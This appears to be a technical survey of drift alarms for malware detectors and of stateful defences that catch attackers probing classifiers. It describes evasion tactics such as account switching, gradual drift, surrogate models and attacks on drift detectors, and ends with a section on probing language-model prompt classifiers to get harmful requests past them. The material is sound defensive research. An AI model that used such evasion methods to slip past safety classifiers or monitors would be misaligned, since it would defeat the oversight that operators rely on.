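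Recent evaluations are mixed. In *FARM* (2026), which proposes a competing method, CADE reached an F1 of about 0.77 on unseen families. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) finds that an accurate Android detector may still give unreliable confidence estimates under drift. This is a problem for any method that sets items aside by confidence, though the paper did not test Transcendent.

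McFadden and colleagues used the classifier's own uncertainty, rather than conformal evaluation, to choose which items to quarantine, but their results help to show how useful quarantine is. They measured F1 over time (as AUT, in per cent) on two Android collections.

| Monthly treatment of the most uncertain apps | Apps from 2014–2018 | Apps from 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| Quarantine 400 | 62.7 | 74.9 |
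| Label 400 and retrain on them | 73.4 | 77.4 |

On the older collection, which Transcendent's developers had also used, retraining on a given number of apps produced about three times the gain of quarantining the same number. The difference was small on the newer collection.

### Alarms as triggers for retraining

Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested in August 2026 whether label-free alarms can decide when to retrain. They took 23,190 samples from the five largest families in KronoDroid, a dated collection of Android malware, and arranged each family in date order in batches of 50. The classifier's task was to tell one family from another. The researchers ran all 20 ordered pairs of families with four types of classifier, and compared three alarms:

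- A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around most of the items in a batch. The alarm goes off when the ratio of items outside the boundary to items inside it changes by more than a set amount, and only then does the machine learn a new boundary.
- A clustering method groups the items of two neighbouring batches and measures how compact and well separated the groups are. A jump in that measure from one pair of batches to the next sets off the alarm.
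- MMD compares each batch with the previous one, using a permutation test.

The table gives the results for a small neural network, with mid-range settings for each alarm.

| Retraining | Accuracy | Models saved, compared with retraining at every batch |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All but the first |
| At every batch | 96.7% | None |
| One-class support vector machine | 94.9% | More than 65% |
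| Clustering | 94.8% | More than 58% |
| MMD | 93.8% | More than 69% |

The one-class machine also needed the least computing time by a wide margin, since it refits only after an alarm. Clustering needed the most.

Retraining after alarms therefore kept most of the benefit of constant retraining. It is less clear that the alarms came at good times. Retraining at every third batch, regardless of the data, would also have avoided training about two-thirds of the models, but the researchers did not test this. They also tuned the classifiers on the test files, so they describe the results as an upper bound.

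Detecting drift would be harder in live use. The researchers sorted the malware by family before applying the alarms, which requires labels, and every retraining used labelled files from the newest batch. The experiment also included no harmless software, so it did not measure how often an office software update would trigger needless retraining.

### Comparing the rules learned in successive windows

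In an April 2026 study, Kalný and colleagues looked for drift in what a model learns. They used 434,426 Windows files from the six largest families in EMBER2024 and reduced the 2,568 features to ten. For each two-month window, they trained a decision tree at most six levels deep and converted it into rules. A rule is a list of conditions, such as a range for a section's entropy (how random its bytes look), followed by a verdict.

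To compare two windows, they gave each feature a weight,

sᵢ = Σ (conditions in the rule that use feature i) / (all conditions in the rule), summed over the rules.

A rule with four conditions, two of which use entropy, adds 0.5 to the weight of entropy. After scaling the weights to add up to 1, the researchers correlated each window's weights with those of the window before and checked whether this similarity predicted the change in accuracy in the next window. They ran the same check on rules from RIPPER, an older rule-learning program, and on the share of items that Transcendent rejected.

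| Signal, with trees that separate two malware families | Mean rank correlation with the accuracy change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree rules | 0.419 | 0.262 |
| RIPPER rules | 0.329 | 0.445 |
| Transcendent, inductive version | 0.230 | 0.420 |
| Transcendent, cross-conformal version | −0.079 | 0.662 |

The tree rules did best on average, but their correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.81 across family pairs. Transcendent did much better on some pairs, such as wacatac and expiro, where its inductive version reached 0.854 and the tree rules reached 0.361. Kalný and colleagues suggest combining the two signals.

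All of these correlations probably use very few points. EMBER2024 covers about fifteen months, which would give each pair of families about six comparisons between two-month windows. With six points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The signal was also weaker in the setting closest to a deployed detector. When the trees separated a family from harmless software, the strongest mean correlation had an absolute value of only 0.224, and its sign varied between families. With two-week windows, it fell to 0.109. Kalný and colleagues suggest that the stable features of harmless files mask changes in the malware.

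The paper reports no running times. Trees this small take little compute to train, but they need labelled files in every window, so the method still has to wait for labels. It might serve as a check once the labels arrive.

### Drift that leaves the inputs unchanged

When ransomware gangs adopt a legitimate remote-support tool, the tool's file stays the same, and so do its features, score and credibility. If the tool is also as common as before, every distance in this section is zero. Only P(y given x), the probability of a label given the features, has changed, and detecting that change requires labels.

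Minnei and colleagues use labels to look for this kind of change. For each feature, they test whether high values are associated with malware or with harmless software, first in the training data and then in a later batch. A feature scores 1 if the association has the same direction in both datasets, −1 if it reverses or is significant in only one, and 0 if it is significant in neither. The stability score is the average across all features. If six features out of ten keep their direction, one reverses, two lose their association and one never had any, the score is (6 − 1 − 2)/10 = 0.3.

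Even when malware changes, it may be too rare for the test to detect the change. In the million-file example, if attackers replaced all 1,000 of their daily files overnight, only 0.1% of the files would be different. D could therefore not exceed 0.001 for any feature, which is below the test's threshold of about 0.0019.

It helps to compare only the files that score above 0.60. There are about 21,949 of these a day, and the 150 lost detections are 0.68% of them. Over a week, the 5% threshold for D is about 0.0049, so the fall in recall would normally show up. This works only if the rest of the group stays steady and the missed files still score above 0.60. The operator needs random audits to find misses with low scores.

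### Attackers who change slowly or imitate normal data

A rolling reference window moves with the data, so it can miss gradual drift. If the 200,000 files in the office example move to the next bin at 10,000 a day for twenty days, the PSI against the previous day never exceeds 0.0012, while the PSI against the original reference window passes 0.1 on day 11 and 0.25 on day 19.

An attacker can benefit from this in the same way. Suppose CADE's cut-off is 3 and each release of a malware family moves the score by 1. If the operator recomputes the family's centre from its latest files, each release may look only slightly unusual. With a fixed centre, the fourth release passes the cut-off. In the August 2026 study, MMD always used the previous batch as its reference, whereas the one-class machine kept the same boundary until an alarm, so slow changes could add up relative to that boundary.

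A running total can also detect small, lasting changes. One standard version, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k),

where xₜ is today's value, μ is its average in a fixed reference window and k is a small allowance for noise. Suppose 2.0% of files normally score between 0.60 and 0.80, and the share rises to 2.1% and stays there. With an allowance of 0.05 percentage points, the total grows by 0.05 a day and passes a limit of 0.3 on the seventh day. A daily alarm set at 2.2% would never go off.

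Fixed references go out of date, however, because harmless software changes too. After a year, the distance from the reference may be above the threshold every day. One solution is to run a rolling alarm for sudden changes alongside a fixed one for slow changes, and replace the fixed window only with data that analysts have audited. If the system refreshes the window automatically, the attacker's recent files become part of what it treats as normal.

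A fixed window protects much less against imitation, because the disguised files stay close to normal data. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that an attacker who knew a tenth of the training files could often get altered malware past both the classifier and a drift detector (CADE or Transcendent). However, CADE caught more of the most heavily altered files.

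## Monitoring changes in what the detector relies on

Attributions can help show which changes matter to the detector, which distances between inputs or scores do not. Attribution drift is a change over time in how much the scores depend on each feature. It can happen even when the detector stays the same. For example, if packed files become common, packing will account for more of the variation in a fixed detector's scores. Kalný and colleagues' rule weights describe something different because they come from a new model trained on labelled files in every window.

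### From attributions to an alarm

An operator can build the alarm in these steps:

1. Compute attributions for a reference period, such as the training data or the detector's first month in service.
2. Compute them for recent traffic with the same method and the same comparison population, since attributions depend on both.
3. Summarise each feature by its average absolute contribution, so that positive and negative values do not cancel, or keep the whole distribution.
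4. Compare the two periods, either by how the features rank or by a distance between distributions.
5. Raise an alarm when the difference passes a threshold.

SageMaker Model Monitor, Amazon's service for watching deployed models, compares rankings. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe its measure, the normalized discounted cumulative gain or NDCG:

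NDCG = [Σ a(f′ᵢ)/log₂(i + 1)] / [Σ a(fᵢ)/log₂(i + 1)].

Here fᵢ is the feature that ranks i-th in the training data, f′ᵢ is the one that ranks i-th in live data, and a(f) is the attribution of feature f in the training data. The logarithm gives more weight to the top positions. An unchanged ranking scores 1, and the service raises an alert when the score is below 0.9.

The worked example in AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* concerns college admissions. In the training data, the attributions are 0.70 for the SAT score, 0.50 for school grades and 0.05 for class rank. In live data the order is exactly reversed, so

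NDCG = (0.05/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2) / (0.70/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2) = 0.69,

which is well below the alert level.

The rule works less well when features have similar attributions. In the toy detector from the first section, 10% of files are packed. A packed file gets a contribution of 0.27 from packing and an unpacked one gets −0.03, so the average absolute contribution is 0.054. Suppose that half of all files are now packed and nothing else has changed. (The figure for imports assumes that a file's count typically differs from the average by 1.2.)

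| Feature | Training attribution | Rank | Live attribution | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 0.084 | 1 | 0.084 | 2 |
| Sensitive imports | 0.060 | 2 | 0.060 | 3 |
| Packing | 0.054 | 3 | 0.150 | 1 |

Packing has moved from last place to first and its attribution has nearly tripled, but the NDCG is 0.92, so there is no alert. Even a complete reversal of the ranking would give 0.899, just low enough to trigger one. The formula uses the live attributions only to order the features, so a large change that doesn't alter the order has no effect on the score. The monitoring jobs also publish every feature's overall SHAP value, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*, so an operator can catch such changes by setting a separate alarm on each feature.

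Average attributions over all files can also hide changes in rare malware. Suppose the toy detector scores a million files a day, and all 1,000 harmful ones are packed today and unpacked tomorrow. Packing's average attribution would fall only from 0.0540 to 0.0538. Monitoring alerts, near-threshold files and the remaining traffic separately is therefore better, though newly missed malware may have moved from the first two groups into the third.

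AWS closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features. Existing customers can keep using it, and the documentation still gives the 0.90 rule. Nigenda and colleagues tested the service's bias alarms and the overhead of collecting data, but not how well the attribution alarm detects real losses of accuracy.

### Shifts that other distances miss

The main argument for monitoring attributions comes from Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Shift*. They define explanation shift as a statistical distance between a model's attributions on old data and on new data. SHAP gives a contribution of zero to any feature the model doesn't use, so changes in unused features don't trigger an alarm. Attributions can also respond to changes in how features combine, which tests that check each feature separately will miss.

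To demonstrate the second advantage, Mougan and colleagues generated two independent, normally distributed features and made the target their product plus a little noise. They trained boosted decision trees on these data, then raised the correlation between the features from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 items from each period, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the inputs found no difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60). The same tests on the SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

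Single-feature tests are a weak baseline for this comparison. Maximum mean discrepancy can also detect a change in correlation, and a test on the scores would probably have worked too, since the share of positive products rises from 50% to about 56%. The result also depends on the model. In the toy detector, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature. If packing and signing began to occur together more often, but each stayed as common as before, the distribution of each feature's attributions would stay the same while the distribution of scores changed.

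The paper *Explanation Shift* (2023) gives an example of a change that a score monitor would miss. A model adds two features, one spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. In the new data, the features swap ranges, which changes the distribution of each feature's attributions but not the distribution of the sums. SHAP contributions add up to the score, so a changed score means that at least one contribution has changed, but several contributions can change and cancel out. If the correct answer is still the sum, however, the model is as accurate after the swap as before. A test on either input would also have detected the change.

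Mougan and colleagues also report that SHAP values can reveal a changed relation between features and label, but they trained a separate model on each relation and compared the two models' attributions. An operator has one fixed detector, which gives identical attributions for identical inputs. The explanation of the remote-support tool's score therefore stays the same after ransomware gangs adopt the tool, and could change only after someone had labelled new cases and retrained the detector.

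In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) continues this work with an "Explanation Shift Detector", which he tests on synthetic data, US census data and a Stack Overflow survey. He reports that it is more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than methods based on distribution shifts. However, such changes do not necessarily reduce the model's accuracy.

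Another part of the thesis compares attributions between social groups by training a classifier to tell the groups apart from their attributions. If its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other) is near 0.5, the attributions are alike. An operator could use the same test to compare attributions from two periods. Because the classifier uses all the attributions together, it could detect that packing and signing had begun to occur in the same files.

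### Shifts that do no harm

An important feature can shift without any loss of accuracy if the model is robust to that shift. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, raise this objection to alarms that combine drift with feature importance. Suppose packing has become common in the toy detector's data because a popular installer now packs harmless programs. A packed, signed program with two sensitive imports scores 0.40, half the alert threshold, so these programs cause no false alerts even though packing's attribution has nearly tripled.

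Decker and colleagues therefore attribute the estimated change in performance, rather than the score, to each feature's shift:

1. Match each new item with its most likely earlier version, using optimal transport, a method that pairs two collections at the lowest total cost (here, the smallest changes to the features).
2. Undo the shift for some of the features and leave it in place for the others.
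3. Repeat this for different sets of features, and use Shapley values to divide the estimated change in performance among them.

In the installer example, the method would pair a packed program with an earlier, unpacked one. An operator would then learn which feature had changed and whether the spread of packing had affected the detector's estimated performance. The method outperformed several alternatives in tests on images, audio and tabular data.

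It still requires estimating performance without labels. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible for arbitrary shifts without extra assumptions. One common approach uses the model's own confidence, which works only if its probabilities remain accurate after the shift. Malware that a detector classifies as benign with high confidence violates this assumption.

### Combining several signals

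In September 2026, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, proposed combining attributions with other label-free signals. Their framework calls for an audit if any of these signals passes its threshold:

- The most important features by SHAP change.
- The most important features in a surrogate decision tree change, after retraining the tree to imitate the model on the new data.
- A classifier can distinguish the new inputs from the old ones.
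- The model's confidence implies that performance has fallen.

The researchers trained random forests and boosted trees on a consumer-spending survey, criminal-justice and credit datasets, and synthetic data. In most tests they then added noise to the inputs. The table shows selected results for random forests. AUC, in per cent, measures how well the model separates positive from negative cases. Overlap is the number of features in both top-five lists divided by the number in at least one.

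| Data and noise | AUC before | AUC after | SHAP overlap | Surrogate overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending, Gaussian | 87.0 | 87.0 | 100% | 25% |
| German credit, Gaussian | 75.7 | 75.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Synthetic, Gaussian | 94.7 | 84.6 | 100% | 67% |
| Communities and crime, uniform | 90.2 | 81.1 | 56% | 11% |

SHAP's top five features stayed the same on the synthetic data while the AUC fell by ten points. The surrogate tree was more sensitive, but it changed more on the consumer data, where the model's performance did not drop, than on the synthetic data. Neither signal reliably indicated how much the noise had harmed the model.

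A separate test used COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. Zafar and colleagues altered the age and race features, and the false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group. The SHAP explanations remained largely stable. (The researchers needed labels to measure those rates, so an operator could not have used them as an immediate alarm.)

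The framework raised an alert for all 22 combinations of data, shift and model, including the German credit case, in which the AUC did not change. The researchers did not run the framework on data without drift, and they acknowledge that it may cause alert fatigue. A small decision tree can select different features merely because it was fitted to a new sample, so the surrogate may add many false alarms. As with other drift alarms, an operator should first run the framework on past traffic.

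### Checking explanations against what malware does

The experiments so far all used synthetic or general data, but research on Windows malware has begun to check whether explanations of drift correspond to changes in what programs do. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) describes one such study, by Guldemir and others. They group files from known malware families by their internal representations and give each file a drift score. They then use integrated gradients, an attribution method for neural networks, to show which EMBER features raised that score.

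The study separately runs capa, a program that lists a file's capabilities, such as encrypting data or contacting a server. It compares the files marked as drifted with the rest, both by capability and by technique in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In some families the two groups behaved differently, and in others they differed less. The comparison is therefore supporting evidence for the explanations in some families, but it does not validate them in general. The attributions also explain why a file looks unusual, which may have little to do with why a detector flagged or passed it.

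Alharbi and Syed propose a check on each file's harmfulness explanation. They map the features with the largest attributions to attack techniques, then compare this set A with the reference set B recorded for the file:

consistency = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

If the explanation points to three techniques, the reference set lists five, and two appear in both, the consistency is (2 × 2)/(3 + 5), or 0.5. Common techniques will sometimes match by chance, so a randomly shuffled mapping provides a baseline. Many header features have no behavioural meaning, so some files will receive no score. Even a high score shows only that the explanation is plausible, since the reference sets may be wrong and the detector may rely on something else.

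Their protocol also includes a more direct test of drift alarms on EMBER2024. The researchers plan to compare each week's features and scores, and optionally its attributions, with a fixed reference period. They plan to measure whether the resulting alarms come earlier than one based on measured performance, at the same false-alarm rate. An operator would need this evidence, and none of the experiments described above provide it for a security detector.

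### Cost and natural instability

The available measurements of computing time come from security data. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, trained detectors on CICIoT2023, a dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, and timed TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees. The middle column below scales his timings for 5,000 items up to a million and is only a rough guide for detectors with other features or trees.

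| Model | Time for 5,000 explanations | Time for a million | Average top-five overlap after small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 5.6 seconds | 19 minutes | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 701 seconds | 39 hours | 0.89 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1.5 seconds | 5 minutes | 0.78 |

The random forest had the fewest false positives and the most stable explanations overall, but explaining a full day's traffic would take longer than a day. A random sample of 5,000 items would be manageable, though at a base rate of 0.1% it would contain only about five harmful ones.

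Explaining only alerts takes less work than explaining every connection, but it leaves out every missed attack. Tolay found that many missed attacks scored far below the alert threshold of 0.5. To include about 95% of the missed attacks, he had to explain everything that XGBoost scored above 0.0065. On a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless connections, this saved only 23% of the work.

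The last column of the table comes from a stability test. Tolay made small changes to nine traffic statistics and kept only the altered versions with the same verdict and nearly the same score. For XGBoost, the median overlap was 0.67, meaning that one of the top five features had been replaced. Attribution sizes also changed more for attacks than for harmless traffic. An analyst who compares two similar alerts may therefore see different reasons even without drift.

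Some explanation methods vary even when the input is identical. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to random variations of the item, and Zafar and colleagues avoided it because they could not have distinguished this randomness from drift. TreeSHAP avoids this problem. Averaging over thousands of files should also remove much of the variation, though the alarm threshold still has to allow for the rest. (Attributions that an attacker has deliberately falsified are a separate problem.)

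Retraining can change attributions too. In Tolay's XGBoost detector, a single feature, Number, accounted for most of the feature importance. When Tolay removed it and retrained the detector, F1 fell only from 0.98560 to 0.98557, because other features carried much the same information. An updated detector can therefore be just as accurate while relying on quite different features, so the operator has to compute new reference attributions after every retraining.

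## Detecting attackers who probe the detector

The alarms in the last two sections compare whole days or weeks of traffic, so they can easily miss an attacker who tests the detector with a few hundred inputs. But those inputs usually resemble each other far more than ordinary ones do. Stateful detection looks for this resemblance by comparing each input with earlier ones.

### Why probing leaves a trace

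An attacker who sees only verdicts learns most from inputs close to the point where the verdict changes. In the toy detector from the first section, a packed, unsigned file with eight sensitive imports scores 0.90 and raises an alert. The same file with seven scores 0.85 and also raises an alert, but with six it scores exactly 0.80 and passes. The attacker can therefore find the boundary with three files that differ only in their number of sensitive imports.

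Real detectors may use thousands of features, and the attacker does not know which ones matter. Searching such a large space produces many similar queries, as Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) explain in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. They studied image classifiers, as did the later work on stateful detection described below. The attacker alters an image in small steps and, before each one, has to try a random sample of nearby images, because a single verdict doesn't show which direction leads to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, one published attack needed an average of 325,200 queries to produce one suitable misclassified image, and another needed 14,720.

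More informative answers shorten the search. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, the median number of queries for one type of attack was 6,447 when the classifier returned only labels and 1,961 when it also returned scores. (Explanations can reduce the number further.)

### The basic algorithm

Chen and colleagues gave each account its own memory. For every new query, their system does the following:

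1. Encode the image as 256 numbers, using a neural network trained to place altered copies of the same image close together.
2. Measure the distance from this encoding to those of the account's stored queries.
3. Average the distances to the k nearest ones.
4. If the average is below a threshold, flag the account. Otherwise, store the encoding.
5. Delete stored encodings after a fixed time or a fixed number of queries.

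In symbols, the system flags query q if

(1/k) × Σ ‖E(q) − E(qᵢ)‖ < τ, summed over the k nearest stored queries qᵢ,

where E is the encoder and τ is the threshold. The encoder is needed because a slight shift or rotation can change almost every pixel while the picture stays recognisably the same. Chen and colleagues set τ so that the system would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived in random order. They chose k = 50. A larger k permits a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, but the system can't flag anything until it has stored k queries.

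The two attacks triggered 6,377 and 288 detections on average before they succeeded. Both triggered one detection per 51 queries, the highest rate possible, because the system clears its memory after each detection and can't trigger another until the 51st query. If the operator closes the account after each detection, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one misclassified image.

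The encodings need little storage. Each takes 512 bytes, so encodings of the 10.8 million queries a very busy account could send in 100 hours would take up 5.5 GB.

### Later designs

Account-level detection relies on new accounts being difficult or expensive for the attacker to get. Li, Shan and colleagues tested Chen and colleagues' system against an attacker who switched accounts after each detection, and the attacks succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. The system flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, as one would expect if it starts afresh after every 51 queries.

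The Blacklight system compares each image query with recent queries from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, slides a short window along the image and computes a hash (a scrambled code) of each window's contents. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint. If a new fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one, Blacklight rejects the query. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 windows, and each pixel value appears in at most 20 of them, so changing one value usually leaves the fingerprint unchanged. The hashing includes a secret random value, which makes it hard for an attacker to work out which changes would alter the fingerprint.

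Blacklight detected every attack in its original tests, usually within seven queries. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The operator can clear Blacklight's memory every day or two to save space. An attacker could pause after each rejection until the next reset, but with daily resets, even the fastest attack would have taken about three years.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines whole groups of queries. It links each query to the most similar earlier one, if the similarity exceeds a minimum, and scores each connected group by adding up the similarities of its links. Suppose an attacker keeps every query just different enough to avoid Blacklight's limit, and each link has a similarity of 0.4. A chain of 40 such queries scores 39 × 0.4 = 15.6, whereas two nearly identical holiday photos score less than 1. A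 statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores, and a neural network then checks whether they have the branching shape typical of an attack. Without the neural network, the false positive rate in one set of tests rose from zero to 5.3%.

In June 2026, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, added the course of the classifier's scores over time. Frames from a security camera look alike, but their scores should vary without a pattern. An attacker chooses each query in light of earlier answers, so the scores tend to move in a direction. The system first collects at least 15 similar queries, then applies the Ljung-Box test, which measures whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. Its statistic is

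Q = n(n + 2) × Σ ρ̂ⱼ²/(n − j), summed from j = 1 to h,

where n is the number of scores, ρ̂ⱼ is the correlation between scores j places apart and h is the largest gap considered. With 15 scores, h = 1 and a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours, Q is 6.6 and the p-value is about 0.01, which is below Lee and colleagues' cut-off of 0.025. With a correlation of 0.3, the p-value is 0.20 and the system lets the series pass.

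| Design | Image collections | Detection | False positives | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | About one attack query in 51 | 0.1%, by choice of threshold | 0.5 GB per million queries |
| Blacklight | Four, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | All attacks, and 62–100% of their queries | Under 0.1% | About 2 GB per million queries |
| Query provenance | Four, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 96% of attack queries | 0.04% | Not given |
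| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 98–100% of attack queries | Average of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet | At most about 25 MB in the tests |

The false positive rates are not comparable, because Lee and colleagues deliberately included thousands of camera images among the harmless queries. With its standard settings, Blacklight averaged 31% on their CIFAR-10 test and 42% on ImageNet. (Lee and colleagues define the rate in one place as the share of harmless queries flagged and in another as the share of flags that are wrong, so the exact meaning of these percentages is uncertain.)

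In a separate test, Lee and colleagues prepared 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones for each image collection. Their system and Blacklight both flagged all the attacks. Their system flagged none of the harmless sequences, while Blacklight flagged 197 on CIFAR-10 and 190 on ImageNet. When they tuned Blacklight to avoid these false alarms, it found only 53 of the 100 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet. Zero false alarms in 300 sequences is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which could produce many false alarms on a busy service.

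### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about the monitoring can disguise the queries, spread them over many accounts or practise on a surrogate model. Chen and colleagues found that attacks using the most effective disguise succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections per successful attack, a third of the lowest figure for undisguised attacks. The attacker would still lose 97 accounts. An attack from a single account that avoided detection altogether would take more than a year if the operator kept queries for 100 hours.

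Blacklight's main weakness is that an attacker can learn something about its limit from each rejection. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested it against OARS, a published method that uses this feedback to adjust an attack. On average, 78% of the attacks succeeded against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA, a similar system based on image hashing. Only 4% succeeded against query provenance. Query provenance did worst on CIFAR-10, where two types of attack succeeded 18% and 20% of the time, because they needed fewer than ten queries on some images and the system doesn't judge a group until it has more than 15 queries.

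Spreading an attack over several accounts does not help the attacker if the system keeps one memory for all accounts. Mixing attack methods did not help much either. Li, Zhang and colleagues combined four attacks in the same stream, and query provenance still caught 94% to 97% of the attack queries.

These success rates depend heavily on which attack the researchers ran. When Lee and colleagues tried OARS on Blacklight with CIFAR-10, neither of their two attacks ever succeeded, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues reported success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two. Lee and colleagues' attacks were probably much weaker, since they needed at least 20,000 queries even without a defence, while Li, Zhang and colleagues' versions needed about 600 and 1,250 on CIFAR-10. That casts doubt on the finding that OARS never beat Lee and colleagues' own system. They also tested OARS only against the system's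 first stage, which groups similar queries, and used only 20 images from each collection.

An attacker can avoid detection entirely by training a surrogate model on other data and perfecting the altered input there, because the real detector receives nothing until the attack is ready. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect this, and suggest also training the classifier on images altered to fool other models. That cut the classifier's error rate on one type of surrogate-based attack from 74% to 14%. However, it nearly doubled the error rate on ordinary images, from 7.8% to 14.6%, an increase few security teams could accept.

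If the attacker instead builds the surrogate from the detector's own answers, the operator may notice. PRADA, an early detector of model extraction, raises an alarm when the distances between a user's queries do not follow the usual bell curve, though an attacker can hide the deviation by adding filler queries. A later system, SEAT, looks for similar queries and can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023).

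### Catching attacks or sparing ordinary users

Hooda and colleagues' main result is a limit on how well any such system can do. Their simplest model describes each item by one number and rounds it to the nearest integer. Each legitimate item belongs near its own integer, and the system makes a false positive when natural variation carries an item into a neighbour's place. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to an earlier item, and the system catches the new query only if it rounds to the same integer. The detection rate then obeys

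detection rate ≤ 1 − [2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)] × (1 − false positive rate),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the noise moves an item by more than half a unit.

| Noise β | Highest possible detection at 0.1% false positives | At 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| 1 | 38.4% | 44.5% |

Accepting a hundred times as many false positives barely raises the ceiling. The attacker's step size matters far more, so the defence works best when an attack requires small steps.

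A more general version of the result replaces rounding with any encoder that roughly preserves distances. In this version, the ceiling also depends on how far apart legitimate items usually are, and it is lower when they are close together. Hooda and colleagues tested the trade-off on up to a million images from each of two collections. For both Blacklight and PIHA, catching more attack queries always meant flagging more harmless ones, and larger steps made the trade-off worse.

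In their own tests of Blacklight, Li, Shan and colleagues allowed attackers to make changes four times as large, and detection of two attacks fell from 100% to 40%. Lowering the matching limit from 25 hashes to 15 raised detection of one attack to 95% but left the other at 40%, and the false positive rate rose to 0.74%. In the million-file example, that rate would mean about 7,400 false alarms a day.

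### From images to files, traffic and email

Image attacks require small steps because the altered picture has to look like the original. A malware author can make larger changes as long as the program keeps working. Saul and colleagues note that packing and encryption can change the features of a stored file without changing what it does when it runs. An encoder that uses only those features may therefore treat two versions of the same malware as unrelated. An encoder based on behaviour should do better, since behaviour is harder to change, but it requires running every file in an isolated environment first, which is slow.

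An attacker can also switch targets. Chen and colleagues point out that their system protects a particular image. An attacker who would accept any misclassified image could try unrelated ones, and about 13 should be enough against a classifier that is 92% accurate. By the same reasoning, a criminal with a stock of unrelated malware would need to try about 20 programs, none resembling another, to get one past a detector with 95% recall, and only five once recall has fallen to 80%.

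Legitimate items are often near-duplicates of each other. A shop may send the same newsletter to 10,000 employees of one company with only the greeting changed, and a rule that flags any close match would flag all but the first. Software updates and routine network connections cause similar false alarms. In the closest published test, which used frames from YouTube videos, Blacklight flagged 32% of harmless queries and query provenance flagged 0.23%.

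Li, Shan and colleagues mention that security teams have long used fingerprints like Blacklight's to find related malware, network intrusions and spam. It is harder to tell whether somebody is using related items to probe the detector. A change of verdict within a group might be a useful clue, because probes are meant to find the point where the verdict changes. Copies of a newsletter, for example, should all get the same verdict. The operator could pick out groups of near-duplicates that contain both alerts and passes, then check whether the scores fall over time.

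This would still flag some innocent people. A small software company whose new program sets off a false alarm may rebuild and resubmit it until the alarm stops, and its scores would fall just as an attacker's do. Analysts would have to look at who sent the files and what the program does.

### Testing where the operator cannot see

Security products often run on the customer's computer, so an attacker can buy a copy, disconnect the machine from the internet and test as many files as the licence allows. The operator receives no record of these tests, so stateful detection cannot catch them. This is one reason to keep part of the detector on a server.

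Attackers can also test their malware on public scanning services. Saul and colleagues cite evidence of malware developers revising their code until VirusTotal shows no detections. This evidence concerns general scanners, so it doesn't establish how often criminals test against a particular company's detector. EMBER2024 includes malicious files that no antivirus product flagged at first, which is consistent with this practice, but new malware could also go undetected at first without any such testing.

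Attackers who test files on a public service leave a trace in the service's records. A detector's operator with access to those records could search for series of similar files that fewer and fewer products flag. If attackers used a private scanner that shared nothing, the operator would not have those records either.

The finished file's score may also be a sign of probing. If the author stopped at the first version that passed, the score may be only slightly below the threshold, which would put the file in the group sampled most heavily by the audit described earlier. This is more likely if the author tested against the same detector, since a file developed against other products could score anywhere.

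### Probing prompt classifiers

When a language model runs only on its provider's servers, every test of the provider's prompt classifier passes through those servers, which gives the provider an advantage over antivirus companies. Persistent probing has still gotten harmful requests past deployed classifiers.

Probing tends to produce many refusals, so an operator can count them for each account. At the refusal rate in the *Constitutional Classifiers++* trial (0.05%), an ordinary account that sends 2,000 prompts a month would average one refusal a month. If refusals were independent, the chance of ten or more in a month would be about one in nine million. In practice they cluster, because a toxicologist or a security researcher may set off the classifier repeatedly in the course of normal work. A high count is therefore a good reason to read the account's prompts, but not to close the account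 automatically.

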